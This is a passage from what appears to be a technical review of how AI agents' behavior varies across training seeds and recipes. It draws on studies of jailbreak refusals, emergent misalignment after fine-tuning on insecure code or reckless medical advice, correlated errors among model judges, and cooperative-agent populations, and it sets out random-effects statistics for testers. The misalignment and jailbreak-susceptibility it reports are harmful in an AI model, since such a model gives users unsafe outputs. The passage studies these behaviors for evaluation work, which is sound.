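The smallest models never reconverged, and ended training about as far apart as they had started. Models agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended up further apart than before training. An average over ordinary text, which consists mostly of common words, can therefore make models trained with different seeds look more alike than they are on unusual text.

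Neither team tested situations in which two rules that fit the training data would give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues used standard benchmarks. Fehlauer and colleagues used text from the same collection as the training data, plus a grammar test that showed a similar pattern. The gender-bias measures in *PolyPythias* came closest to testing dispositions. They varied a good deal, but the researchers attributed this to unreliable tests.

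### Data, pretraining run and post-training seed in one experiment

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining data, the pretraining seed and the post-training seed. They started with 1-billion-parameter models that another team had pretrained on each of 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset. They gave every model the same post-training with two seeds, which produced 150 models. They then tested these models on 3,212 prompts that tried to get around their safety training. For each prompt, they measured the share of a model's 20 responses that were not refusals, and they correlated these rates between models after correcting for sampling noise.

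| What two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Dataset and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Dataset only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the post-training seed hardly affected which prompts a model refused. Changing the pretraining run had a much larger effect, and changing the dataset as well added only a little more. The effects ranked in this order for all 25 datasets. Among smaller models, too, those that shared a pretraining run were more alike in which prompts they refused than those that shared only a dataset.

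Knowing the developer's seed would barely help. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice on different hardware, using the same seed, starting weights and data order. Models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds. This fits the one-bit experiments on image classifiers.

The dataset mattered far more for how often a model complied overall than for its behavior on single inputs. It accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall compliance rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. As with image classifiers, the recipe had more influence on the general tendency than on single inputs, where chance dominated.

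Suppose a tester fine-tunes a single pretrained model with many post-training seeds and calculates a 95% range from the results. Given these shares, and if all three sources of variation follow normal distributions, that range would contain only about 47% of models drawn at random from the whole collection. If the tester also repeated pretraining on the same dataset, the range would contain about 75%. These figures are rough, because the confidence interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%. Both would probably be lower for an agent of unknown origin, since all 150 models had the same architecture and post-training method.

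The pattern of refusals can also help a tester choose surrogates. Chang and colleagues matched each model to the one from the other post-training seed with the most similar refusals. This identified the right pretraining run in all 75 cases, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. A tester who suspects that the agent comes from a public pretrained model could look for a similar match and train surrogates from that pretrained model. The researchers showed this only for a new seed of the same post-training, so matching might be less reliable if the agent was fine-tuned differently.

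Nobody has published the same comparison for large models, largely because it would take so much compute. Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 A100 GPU hours for a single pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Fine-tuning the same model again

Evidence from larger models also suggests that the pretrained model matters more than the fine-tuning that follows. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when its description mentions survival instead of death. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on both its own and the other's instruction data, with three seeds per combination. The biases varied moderately between seeds, and some were near zero with one seed and much higher with another.

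The models grouped mainly by their pretrained starting point. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which approaches 1 for tight, well-separated groups and is near 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by starting point and 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data. Both scores are low, so the groups overlap considerably. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining data, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

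Fine-tuning seeds can still matter a lot. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results from five seeds for each combination of model and data. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another, when it also generated its answers with some randomness.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion parameters whose results varied more between three fine-tuning seeds than with any change of data or recipe in the study. As with the BERT models, the effect of the seed depended on the test. The share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41% between the runs, but all three wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek, as intended, and at nearly the same length.

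Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, directly compared fine-tuning seeds with different models, using language-model judges that pick the better of two answers. They trained two judges from Qwen2.5-7B with the same reinforcement-learning method but different seeds, then measured whether the two tended to be wrong on the same items. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, depending on the prompt style, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

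To express what an extra judge contributes, Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges a group of $n$ is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the average error correlation. Adding the judge with the second seed raised the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11, but any new member adds little to a group whose errors already correlate. With six judges and an average correlation of 0.24, a seventh would add only 0.14 if it correlated with the others to the same degree. Two judges on their own are equivalent to 1.45 independent ones if their correlation is 0.375, and to 1.61 if it is 0.24.

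So the new seed provided a little less variety than a different model would have. This result comes from one pair of seeds from one pretrained model, and another pair could have given a different result. These correlations also can't be compared with Chang and colleagues' 0.984, which they calculated from 20 responses per prompt and corrected for noise. Hossain and colleagues compared single verdicts, and the judges they trained this way were right only 62% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%, so many of the verdicts may have been nearly random.

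### Different companies, similar mistakes

If model families behaved alike, not knowing a model's training recipe would matter less to a tester. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the public Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked at random from the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

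More accurate models shared more of their errors. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts about 74% agreement between two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Being from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, being from the same company adds about 7 points and having the same architecture adds about 8.

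Some models may be more closely related than outsiders know. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues found no public statement of any connection between them.

The more recent judge study, by Hossain and colleagues, found the same tendency. They tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Among six high-end models, errors correlated at 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. For pairs of one high-end model and one small open model, the correlation was only 0.07. Small surrogates may therefore predict a highly capable agent's behavior poorly, even if they come from many families.

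Other measurements suggest that model family is a poor predictor of how differently two models behave. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 models to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Across individual pairs, that share ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

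Testers can measure how similar two models are rather than guess from their names. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, controlling for length and which characters the answers contain. On all ten benchmarks, pairs whose answers shared less structure chose the same wrong answers less often. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22.

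### What shared errors say about the between-recipe spread

Different training recipes may produce a narrower spread of behavior than the variety of companies would lead one to expect. Hossain and colleagues point out that judges can share pretraining data, post-training procedures and blind spots. If most developers use similar web text and methods, their recipes differ more in detail than in effect, and surrogates from a few recipes could represent many others.

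But the similarity may also come from the tests. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and one is often more plausible than the rest. Two models can both choose it without having much else in common. Kim and colleagues calculate chance agreement as if all wrong answers were equally plausible, so the agreement they found may be less surprising than it looks.

Forecasts have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 forecasting questions, several times the level typical of human forecasters. Some correlation is expected, though, because sensible forecasters all err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

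Chang and colleagues showed that the choice of test prompts can hide much of the difference between models. Some of their prompts were easy for every model to refuse and others were hard, which makes any two models look alike. They could estimate this shared difficulty for 1,212 of the prompts. When they subtracted it, the gap in correlation between pairs of models that share a pretraining run and pairs that share only a dataset grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, models from separate runs correlated at no more than about 0.48 after the subtraction.

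A test of goals is meant to remove shared difficulty in much the same way. Agreement on benchmarks, like strong classifiers' agreement on ordinary photos, is therefore little reason to assume a narrow spread on such a test.

### Seeds and models under the same fine-tuning

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked at behavior that training did not specify. To study emergent misalignment, they fine-tuned 12 open models from four families on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two seeds. Each fine-tuned model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

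The table shows how much lower the model trained on insecure code scored than its counterpart trained on secure code. It leaves out one model with a result for only one seed.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
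| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |

These figures give a standard deviation of about 0.53 points between seeds of one model and 1.20 points between models. Seeds account for roughly 16% of the variance, or 28% without DeepSeek-V3.1, the most extreme model. The true share is probably smaller, because the differences between seeds include scoring noise. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 1 point for some entries, such as those for GPT-OSS-20B. Fine-tuning only one of these models with new seeds would have missed most of the variation.

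The seed still affected which models became significantly misaligned. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so with both seeds. Three of the 11 models did so with only one, so a single run would have misrepresented them.

Model family explains less of the gap than the table might suggest. The DeepSeek models had the largest average gap, but they are also by far the largest models, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that size and family are hard to separate. The Qwen and Llama models had almost the same average gap, 0.51 and 0.57 points. Within the Llama family, two models with 70 billion parameters differed by about 1.5 points, possibly because one was a base model and the other had already been post-trained.

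The differences between models also depended on the fine-tuning data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became significantly misaligned, and the larger ones were more severely misaligned. With that data, a tester could have predicted from any one model that the others would become misaligned too, but not how severely.

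## Which kinds of variety prepare an agent for an unknown partner

Researchers who build cooperative agents train them with a population of simulated partners, then pair them with a partner they have never met, often a person. The simulated partners correspond to a tester's surrogates, and the new partner corresponds to the agent under test. Several teams have built such populations in different ways, so their results give some idea of which kinds of variety matter. But these teams measure how well the trained agent works with the new partner, not whether any simulated partner behaves like that partner.

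### Fictitious Co-Play

Most of these experiments use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they fill a pot with ingredients, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it in a dish. Both get the same reward for each delivery. In one kitchen the cooks walk around a ring and block each other unless they go the same way. Clockwise and counterclockwise work equally well, so an agent that practices only with copies of itself may learn one direction and be a poor partner for anyone who prefers the other.

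Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a method called Fictitious Co-Play, which has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents with different seeds, each playing with copies of itself. Keep three checkpoints from every run: the untrained network, the one that earns about half the final reward, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners for the price of 32 training runs.
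2. Freeze these partners and train a new agent to earn as much reward as it can with partners drawn at random from the population.

Different seeds should settle on different conventions, and earlier checkpoints play less skillfully. To test what each kind of variety contributed, Strouse and colleagues also built populations without the earlier checkpoints, and populations whose 32 agents used four architectures, with or without memory and with narrow or wide layers.

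They then tested the trained agents with three kinds of unfamiliar partners: a network trained to imitate human players, a "diverse" group of 60 agents trained through self-play, and a few untrained networks. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game across five kitchens.

| Newcomer | Seeds only | Seeds and architectures | Seeds and checkpoints | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
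| Model of human play | 4.7 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| "Diverse" agents | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Untrained networks | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

Seeds alone gave the worst result with every kind of newcomer. Varying the architecture added about two deliveries when all the partners were fully trained agents, but nothing once the population included earlier checkpoints. The drop from 10.6 to 9.9 in that case could be chance, given standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.6 across training seeds. Without architectural variety, checkpoints added between 4.3 and 7.6 deliveries, so one kind of variety can partly substitute for another, though not equally well.

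Checkpoints help even when they don't increase the number of partners. A population of 12 partners, made up of three checkpoints from each of four runs, led to 8.4 deliveries with the human model, compared with 4.7 for 32 finished agents. With checkpoints included, increasing the number of runs from 32 to 128 raised deliveries only from 10.6 to 10.8.

Strouse and colleagues varied the partners' architectures only in memory and layer width, and didn't vary their hyperparameters or rewards. Zaidi and colleagues found that classifiers with slightly altered designs gave similar predictions, so larger differences in design might have helped more.

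### How unfamiliar the newcomers were

The 60 "diverse" newcomers came from five new seeds, four architectures and three stages of training. Apart from the new seeds, they varied in the same ways as the population that combined all three kinds of variation. The untrained newcomers were a subset of these 60. An agent that had practiced with checkpoints had already practiced with many untrained networks, which were entirely absent from practice with only finished agents.

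This probably explains much of the difference in the "diverse" row, since a third of those newcomers were untrained too. If an agent did as well with them as with the newcomers in the last row, its scores with the other two thirds would be about 9.9 for seeds only, 11.3 for seeds and architectures, and 12.5 for both populations with checkpoints. Untrained newcomers would then account for 2.5 of the 4.3 deliveries separating seeds only from seeds and checkpoints.

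The model of human play is the harder test because none of the populations contained anything derived from human games. The model is a single network trained on little data, but an experiment with 114 people supports the result. Participants delivered significantly more soups with an agent that had practiced with checkpoints than with one that had not. Strouse and colleagues did not test the effect of architecture with people.

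An earlier checkpoint has trained for less time than a finished agent and is also a weaker player. In this game, the weakness may have been what mattered. People stood still most of the time, which finished agents seldom do, so an agent that had practiced with slow or clumsy partners had an advantage. Someone testing a competent agent can leave out untrained surrogates, but half-trained ones may be useful if the tester doesn't know when the developers stopped training.

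### When newcomers differ in role

Checkpoints did not help prepare agents for newcomers with different roles and preferences. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of population in four games, mostly with four partners per population. Its 16 hand-written newcomers included a cook who loads the pot but never serves and another who only fetches dishes and delivers soup.

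In Overcooked, agents that practiced with finished seeds earned an average reward of 63 with these newcomers, compared with 41 for Fictitious Co-Play. Both figures had standard deviations above 50 across five runs, so neither population was clearly better. In the other three games, the two populations led to nearly equal rewards. Teiletche and colleagues explain that checkpoints from a run follow the same strategy as the finished agent and differ only in skill.

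Teiletche and colleagues also examined which strategies the seeds had found in a game where two players earn a reward by meeting at any of four equally good landmarks. They trained five populations of four seeds each. On average, the four seeds in a population chose 2.8 different landmarks, and in one population they all chose the same one.

The researchers describe this as a collapse in variety, but four seeds that each picked a landmark at random would cover only 2.7 of the four landmarks on average, so the populations were probably just too small. If every landmark is equally likely, 16 seeds would cover all four about 96% of the time.

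In Overcooked, by contrast, more seeds would probably not have helped. All 20 agents spent most of their effort carrying onions to the pot, and serving made up less than 0.5% of their actions. If none of 20 runs produces a server, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of all runs would. The agents almost never finished a soup and may have needed more training, so the result may not apply to skilled agents.

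PopGen uses a language model to describe different ways to play and then turn each description into a program. Agents that practiced with these programs had the highest average reward in all four games and did best with 14 of the 16 newcomers. In Overcooked they averaged 121, compared with 86 for the next best method, but the error bars overlapped. The comparison may also favor PopGen, because the newcomers were hand-written programs and may have resembled its partners more than they resembled trained networks, though the language model never saw the newcomers' descriptions. Teiletche and colleagues did not test the agents with people.

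### Rewarding partners for being different

Other methods train the partners themselves to differ. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) introduced a method known as MEP, which gives the partners a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of their average behavior. As Teiletche and colleagues show, this bonus has two parts:

$$H(\bar\pi)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(\pi_k)+\operatorname{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K)$$

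Here $\pi_k$ gives the probabilities with which partner $k$ takes each action in a given situation, $\bar\pi$ is the average over all $K$ partners, and $H$ is entropy. The last term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the partners. The formula separates variation within each partner from variation between them, so the bonus can increase when each partner acts more randomly, even if none of them learns a new strategy.

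Another method, CoMeDi, trains partners one at a time. Each new partner must play well with a copy of itself but badly with whichever earlier partner suits it best. An extra training step discourages the new partner from deliberately spoiling the game when paired with an earlier one.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, compared both methods with Fictitious Co-Play in games with 80 people. They also used each population to train a generative model of partners, in three steps:

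1. Pair up the partners and record 100,000 games.
2. Train one network to compress a player's record into 16 numbers that describe its style, and another to predict the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far.
3. Draw new sets of 16 numbers at random. Each set makes the second network play in a different style, so a new agent can practice with an almost unlimited supply of partners.

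The table shows the average reward with people in two kitchens. The harder one allows both onion and tomato soup, and mixing the ingredients ruins the dish.

| Source of partners | Standard kitchen | With generative model | Harder kitchen | With generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |

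MEP did much better than Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, while CoMeDi did better in one and worse in the other. The generative model raised every score, although the increase for MEP in the standard kitchen was not statistically significant. It helped Fictitious Co-Play most, roughly doubling its scores. This suggests that the original 24 partners lacked many styles that fall between theirs or combine them.

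A generative model can't supply a strategy that is entirely missing from its data. CoMeDi's population in the harder kitchen never used tomatoes, because the method disfavors partners that could ruin each other's soup. The generative model trained on that population never used them either. A tester could likewise use such a model to fill gaps between surrogates, but not to discover how agents from an untried training recipe would behave.

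Practicing with a simple imitation of recorded human play was sometimes more useful than any of this variety. In the harder kitchen, an agent that did so scored 85.3, more than agents that practiced with any of the three populations without a generative model. In the standard kitchen it scored 53.5, well below MEP.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) presents a more recent method, which searches a generative model for partners that the agent handles badly and trains the agent with them. The paper reports better results than any earlier method, both in simulation and with people. This is a sensible way to train a robust agent, but it overrepresents difficult partners, so the resulting spread is not a reliable estimate of how much agents normally vary.

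### Coping with a newcomer without having met anyone like it

An agent can do well with a newcomer that resembles none of its training partners because the newcomer is easy to work with. In the landmark game, one of Teiletche and colleagues' newcomers goes to whichever landmark is closest to its teammate. Every method scored between 1.93 and 2.00 out of 2 with this newcomer, including those whose populations covered only some of the landmarks. Fictitious Co-Play scored 0.40 with a newcomer that always goes to the farthest landmark.

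Variety in the surroundings can also make up for a lack of variety in partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents only with copies of themselves, but in a huge number of randomly generated kitchens. In tests with 80 people, these agents scored higher than agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, even though only the Fictitious Co-Play agents had trained in the test kitchens. They scored lower than agents trained by E3T, a method that adds randomness to a single partner's actions. They also had the fewest collisions with people, so they may have learned to keep out of a partner's way whatever the partner was doing.

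Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained partners with different seeds across many kitchens, kept checkpoints, and trained a new agent with these partners in many kitchens. The new agent earned more with 73 people than agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi or Jha and colleagues' method.

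They also measured how much the partners in each population differed, using eight agents per method and the Jensen-Shannon divergence defined above. Averaged over five kitchens, the divergence was 0.299 for their own population, 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.336 for MEP and 0.429 for CoMeDi. By this measure, the most successful agent had practiced with the least varied population. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the partners, because that agent also practiced in many kitchens and learned to predict what would happen next. But it shows that a population's measured diversity is a poor guide to how well the population prepares an agent.

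The average can also hide near-duplicates. In one kitchen, two of MEP's eight partners diverged from each other by only 0.005, despite the bonus for unpredictability.

Testing whether a population covers a newcomer requires comparing the newcomer's choices with those of the partners, preferably after leaving whole families of agents out of the population.

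## Estimating the spread from a planned set of training runs

Researchers choose simulated partners to train one good agent, so these partners are not a random sample of the agents someone might meet. To estimate how much behavior could vary when the training recipe is unknown, a tester has to plan a set of training runs for that purpose. Statisticians have long used a suitable design, mainly for laboratory measurements and for combining medical studies. It separately estimates the spread from seeds and the spread from recipes.

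### Choosing the recipes

The procedure has six steps:

1. List everything the tester knows about the agent's training.
2. Put a probability distribution over everything else, such as the learning rate, the curriculum and the stopping point.
3. Draw recipes at random from this distribution.
4. For every candidate goal, train surrogates with each recipe, using at least two seeds per recipe.
5. Run all the surrogates through the test and estimate the average behavior, the within-recipe variance and the between-recipe variance for each goal.
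6. Work out how probable the agent's behavior is under each goal.

Any fact about the agent helps in the first step, because it fixes part of the recipe and usually narrows the between-recipe spread. For example, a developer who publishes an agent's weights also reveals its architecture, and a release date rules out later methods and data.

The distribution in the second step depends on a judgment about what developers do. It is safer to draw whole recipes from published work and then vary their details than to draw every setting independently. Independent draws would produce combinations that no developer would use, because a learning rate that suits one architecture can ruin another. Developers also tune their settings, so the tester should tune each drawn recipe and drop any that never produce a competent agent. The tester should not pick extreme recipes on purpose, because that would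 exaggerate the spread.

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, call studies exchangeable if someone expects their results to differ but can't tell beforehand which will be higher. Medical researchers have to judge whether this is true of studies that others designed. In this design, it is automatically true of the surrogates because the tester draws their recipes at random. The tester still has to judge whether the agent's recipe could have come from the same distribution. It could not have if, for example, the tester knows that the agent is much larger than the surrogates and that size affects the behavior.

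Every goal should be trained with the same recipes, so that differences between recipes aren't mistaken for differences between goals. Sheshadri and colleagues trained language models this way, using the same four combinations of methods for each of 14 hidden behaviors. They trained only one model per behavior and recipe, 56 in total, so the collection can't show how much seeds matter. With ambiguous goals, some of the training has to change along with the goal, like the position of the coin in CoinRun.

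Each new run should use new random values for every source of randomness, since this takes no extra compute, though it may add little variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in a language model's loss of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order did, and 0.0082 when both did, with five runs in each case. For an image generator, however, *The FID Lottery* (2026) finds that varying a single source of randomness gave between 51% and 77% of the full standard deviation. Randomizing only one source in that case would have missed a substantial part of the within-recipe spread.

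Public collections of models can replace some of the training. *DataDecide* (2025) describes a collection of 1,050 language models in 14 sizes, from which Chang and colleagues took their pretrained models. A tester could fine-tune these models toward each goal instead of pretraining new ones. Only the largest models, at 1 billion parameters, have three complete runs per dataset. At the other sizes, the second and third runs stopped after a quarter of the planned compute.

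### The random-effects model

Take one candidate goal, with $k$ recipes and $n$ seeds per recipe. The behavior of the surrogate with recipe $i$ and seed $j$ is

$$B_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all plausible recipes, $a_i$ is the shift that recipe $i$ causes, and $e_{ij}$ is the effect of the seed. Statisticians call this a random-effects model because it treats the shifts $a_i$ as random draws. Their variance $\sigma_{\text{rec}}^2$ and the seeds' variance $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2$ are the two terms in the law of total variance, and the tester can estimate them with

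$$\hat\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i^2, \qquad \hat\sigma_{\text{rec}}^2 = S^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n}$$

Here $s_i^2$ is the variance among the seeds of recipe $i$, and $S^2$ is the variance among the $k$ recipe averages. The subtraction is necessary because averages over a few seeds would differ even if the recipes had no effect. If the result is negative, researchers usually set it to zero, but a zero from a few recipes doesn't show that recipes are unimportant.

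A 95% prediction interval is a range meant to contain the behavior of one new agent 95% of the time. Francq, Lin and Hoyer (2019), in *Confidence, prediction, and tolerance in linear mixed models*, build it from the total variance plus the uncertainty in the estimated average:

$$\hat\mu \pm t\,\sqrt{\hat\sigma_{\text{rec}}^2 + \hat\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \frac{S^2}{k}}$$

The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. It approaches 1.96 as the number of recipes grows, and is larger when there are few recipes because the variance estimate is less precise.

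### Four recipes, five seeds each

Suppose a tester trains surrogates for one goal with four recipes and five seeds per recipe, and records the share of trials in which each takes the left path. The recipe averages are 0.90, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.55, and the variance between seeds is 0.0025 (a standard deviation of 0.05).

The overall average is 0.75 and the variance of the four recipe averages is 0.025. Seeds account for 0.0025/5 = 0.0005 of that, which leaves a between-recipe variance of 0.0245. The total variance is 0.0245 + 0.0025 = 0.027, so the total standard deviation is 0.16, more than three times the 0.05 from seeds alone.

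With four recipes, $t$ is 3.18 if the tester uses $k-1 = 3$ degrees of freedom, and the prediction interval is 0.75 ± 0.58. The interval is wide partly because agents really vary and partly because four recipes are too few to estimate well how much recipes vary in general. If the tester knew the average and both variances exactly, the interval would be ± 0.32. A tester who had trained only the fourth recipe would have predicted 0.55 ± 0.15, which excludes a typical agent from the first or third recipe.

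The next table shows how the interval would change with other designs, assuming that the estimated variances stayed the same.

| Recipes | Seeds per recipe | Total runs | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 | ± 0.58 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | ± 0.58 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | ± 0.39 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | ± 0.35 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | ± 0.34 |

Spreading the original 20 runs over ten recipes narrowed the interval by a third, while using ten times as many seeds hardly changed it. Running one seed per recipe narrows the interval further, but the tester can't separate the variance due to seeds from the variance due to recipes.

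If each surrogate plays only 100 trials, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 0.04, which would account for most of the apparent seed effect in this example. With 1,000 trials, the standard deviation falls to 0.014.

### How far to trust the interval

Methods differ in the degrees of freedom they use to set the multiplier. Higgins and colleagues use $k-2$, which would widen the interval in the example to ± 0.78, while Francq and colleagues' method gives about 3.5 and an interval of ± 0.54. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes the $k-2$ rule as an ad hoc adjustment. With 20 recipes, the choice would hardly matter.

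A method that is right on average can still be far off in a single case. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói et al., 2026) simulated thousands of sets of medical studies. In one setting with five studies per set, the best method's 95% intervals contained about 95% of the true effects on average, but 60% of the intervals contained more than 99% of them, and a few contained only 20% to 60%. A tester has only one interval and can't tell whether it is too wide or too narrow. The intervals became consistently accurate only when the number of studies was very large, such as 100, and the studies differed widely in their true effects.

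Francq and colleagues' own simulations were somewhat more encouraging. Average coverage was above 93% with five or more groups (recipes, in this case). Francq and colleagues describe three groups as a bare minimum. Their intervals performed worst when there were few groups and most of the variance was between groups. The invented example is such a case, because recipes account for 91% of its variance.

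*Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* also recommends giving a confidence interval for the between-group standard deviation. In the example, the interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.59. The upper end is impossible because a quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, include this uncertainty in the prediction interval. Their method repeatedly draws a plausible between-group variance, then an average consistent with that variance, then a value for a new group, and computes the interval from the resulting values.

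When agents go through several training stages, the variance model needs a term for each stage, as in Chang and colleagues' breakdown of compliance rates. *GSLM2* (2026) studies a spoken-language system whose developers first pretrain a speech encoder and then train a language model on its output. The encoder's pretraining accounted for an estimated 67% to 98% of the variance between runs, depending on the benchmark. Francq and colleagues warn that leaving out such a level of variation, or merging it with another, can underestimate the total variance.

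### Why varying more choices can save compute

The most detailed study of how to allocate a limited number of runs concerns performance. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) examines how reliably researchers can say that one learning method beats another. Bouthillier and colleagues used five tasks: classifying images, outlining objects in images, two language tasks with BERT, and predicting whether protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source of randomness, they trained 200 models, varying only that source. They also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three common search methods.

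Data sampling, meaning which examples end up in the training and test sets, caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half that amount, about the same as the order of the data. Repeating the hyperparameter search caused roughly as much variance as changing the starting weights. As in Summers and Dinneen's experiments, the separate variances did not add up to the total.

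The large effect of data sampling may matter less to a tester. On the three classification tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues could explain it well by the noise that comes from test sets of limited size. A tester who can generate thousands of new levels can reduce that noise without training more models.

They then compared two ways to estimate a method's average performance. The ideal way repeats the whole process, including the hyperparameter search, for every run. The faster way searches once and reuses the settings. For 100 runs, the ideal way took 1,070 hours and the faster way took 21. The table shows how many ideal runs gave the same precision as 100 runs with reused settings.

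| What the cheap runs varied | Equivalent number of ideal runs |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 2 at best |
| Data split only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except the hyperparameter search | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

Adding sources of variation makes an estimate more precise because it lowers the correlation between runs. Runs with something in common share its effect, and averaging can't remove a shared effect. Correlated runs therefore give only as much information as a smaller number of independent runs, as with the language-model judges that Hossain and colleagues studied.

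In the four-recipe example, two seeds of one recipe have a correlation of 0.0245/0.027, or 0.91. By the formula for the effective number of judges, five seeds of one recipe provide as much information about the overall average as 1.08 surrogates with independent recipes. With an unlimited number of seeds, this figure rises to 1.10.

The 51-fold saving applies only to estimating an average. The runs that achieve it all share one set of hyperparameters, so a tester can't use them to estimate the between-recipe term. On some tasks, 100 of these runs were only about as informative as two ideal runs, even when everything except the hyperparameters varied.

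The sources of variation may also rank differently for goals than for performance. A hyperparameter search selects for good performance, so repeated searches should end with similar performance. When two goals earn the same reward in training, the search doesn't select between them, so settings that perform equally well could lead to different goals. Bouthillier and colleagues also note that their framework doesn't apply to finished models whose training the user can't control, which excludes the agent under test but not the surrogates.

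If every recipe needs its own search, it makes sense to train more seeds once the tester has paid for it. Suppose setting up a recipe costs $c$ times as much as one training run. For a fixed budget, the number of seeds per recipe that gives the most precise average is

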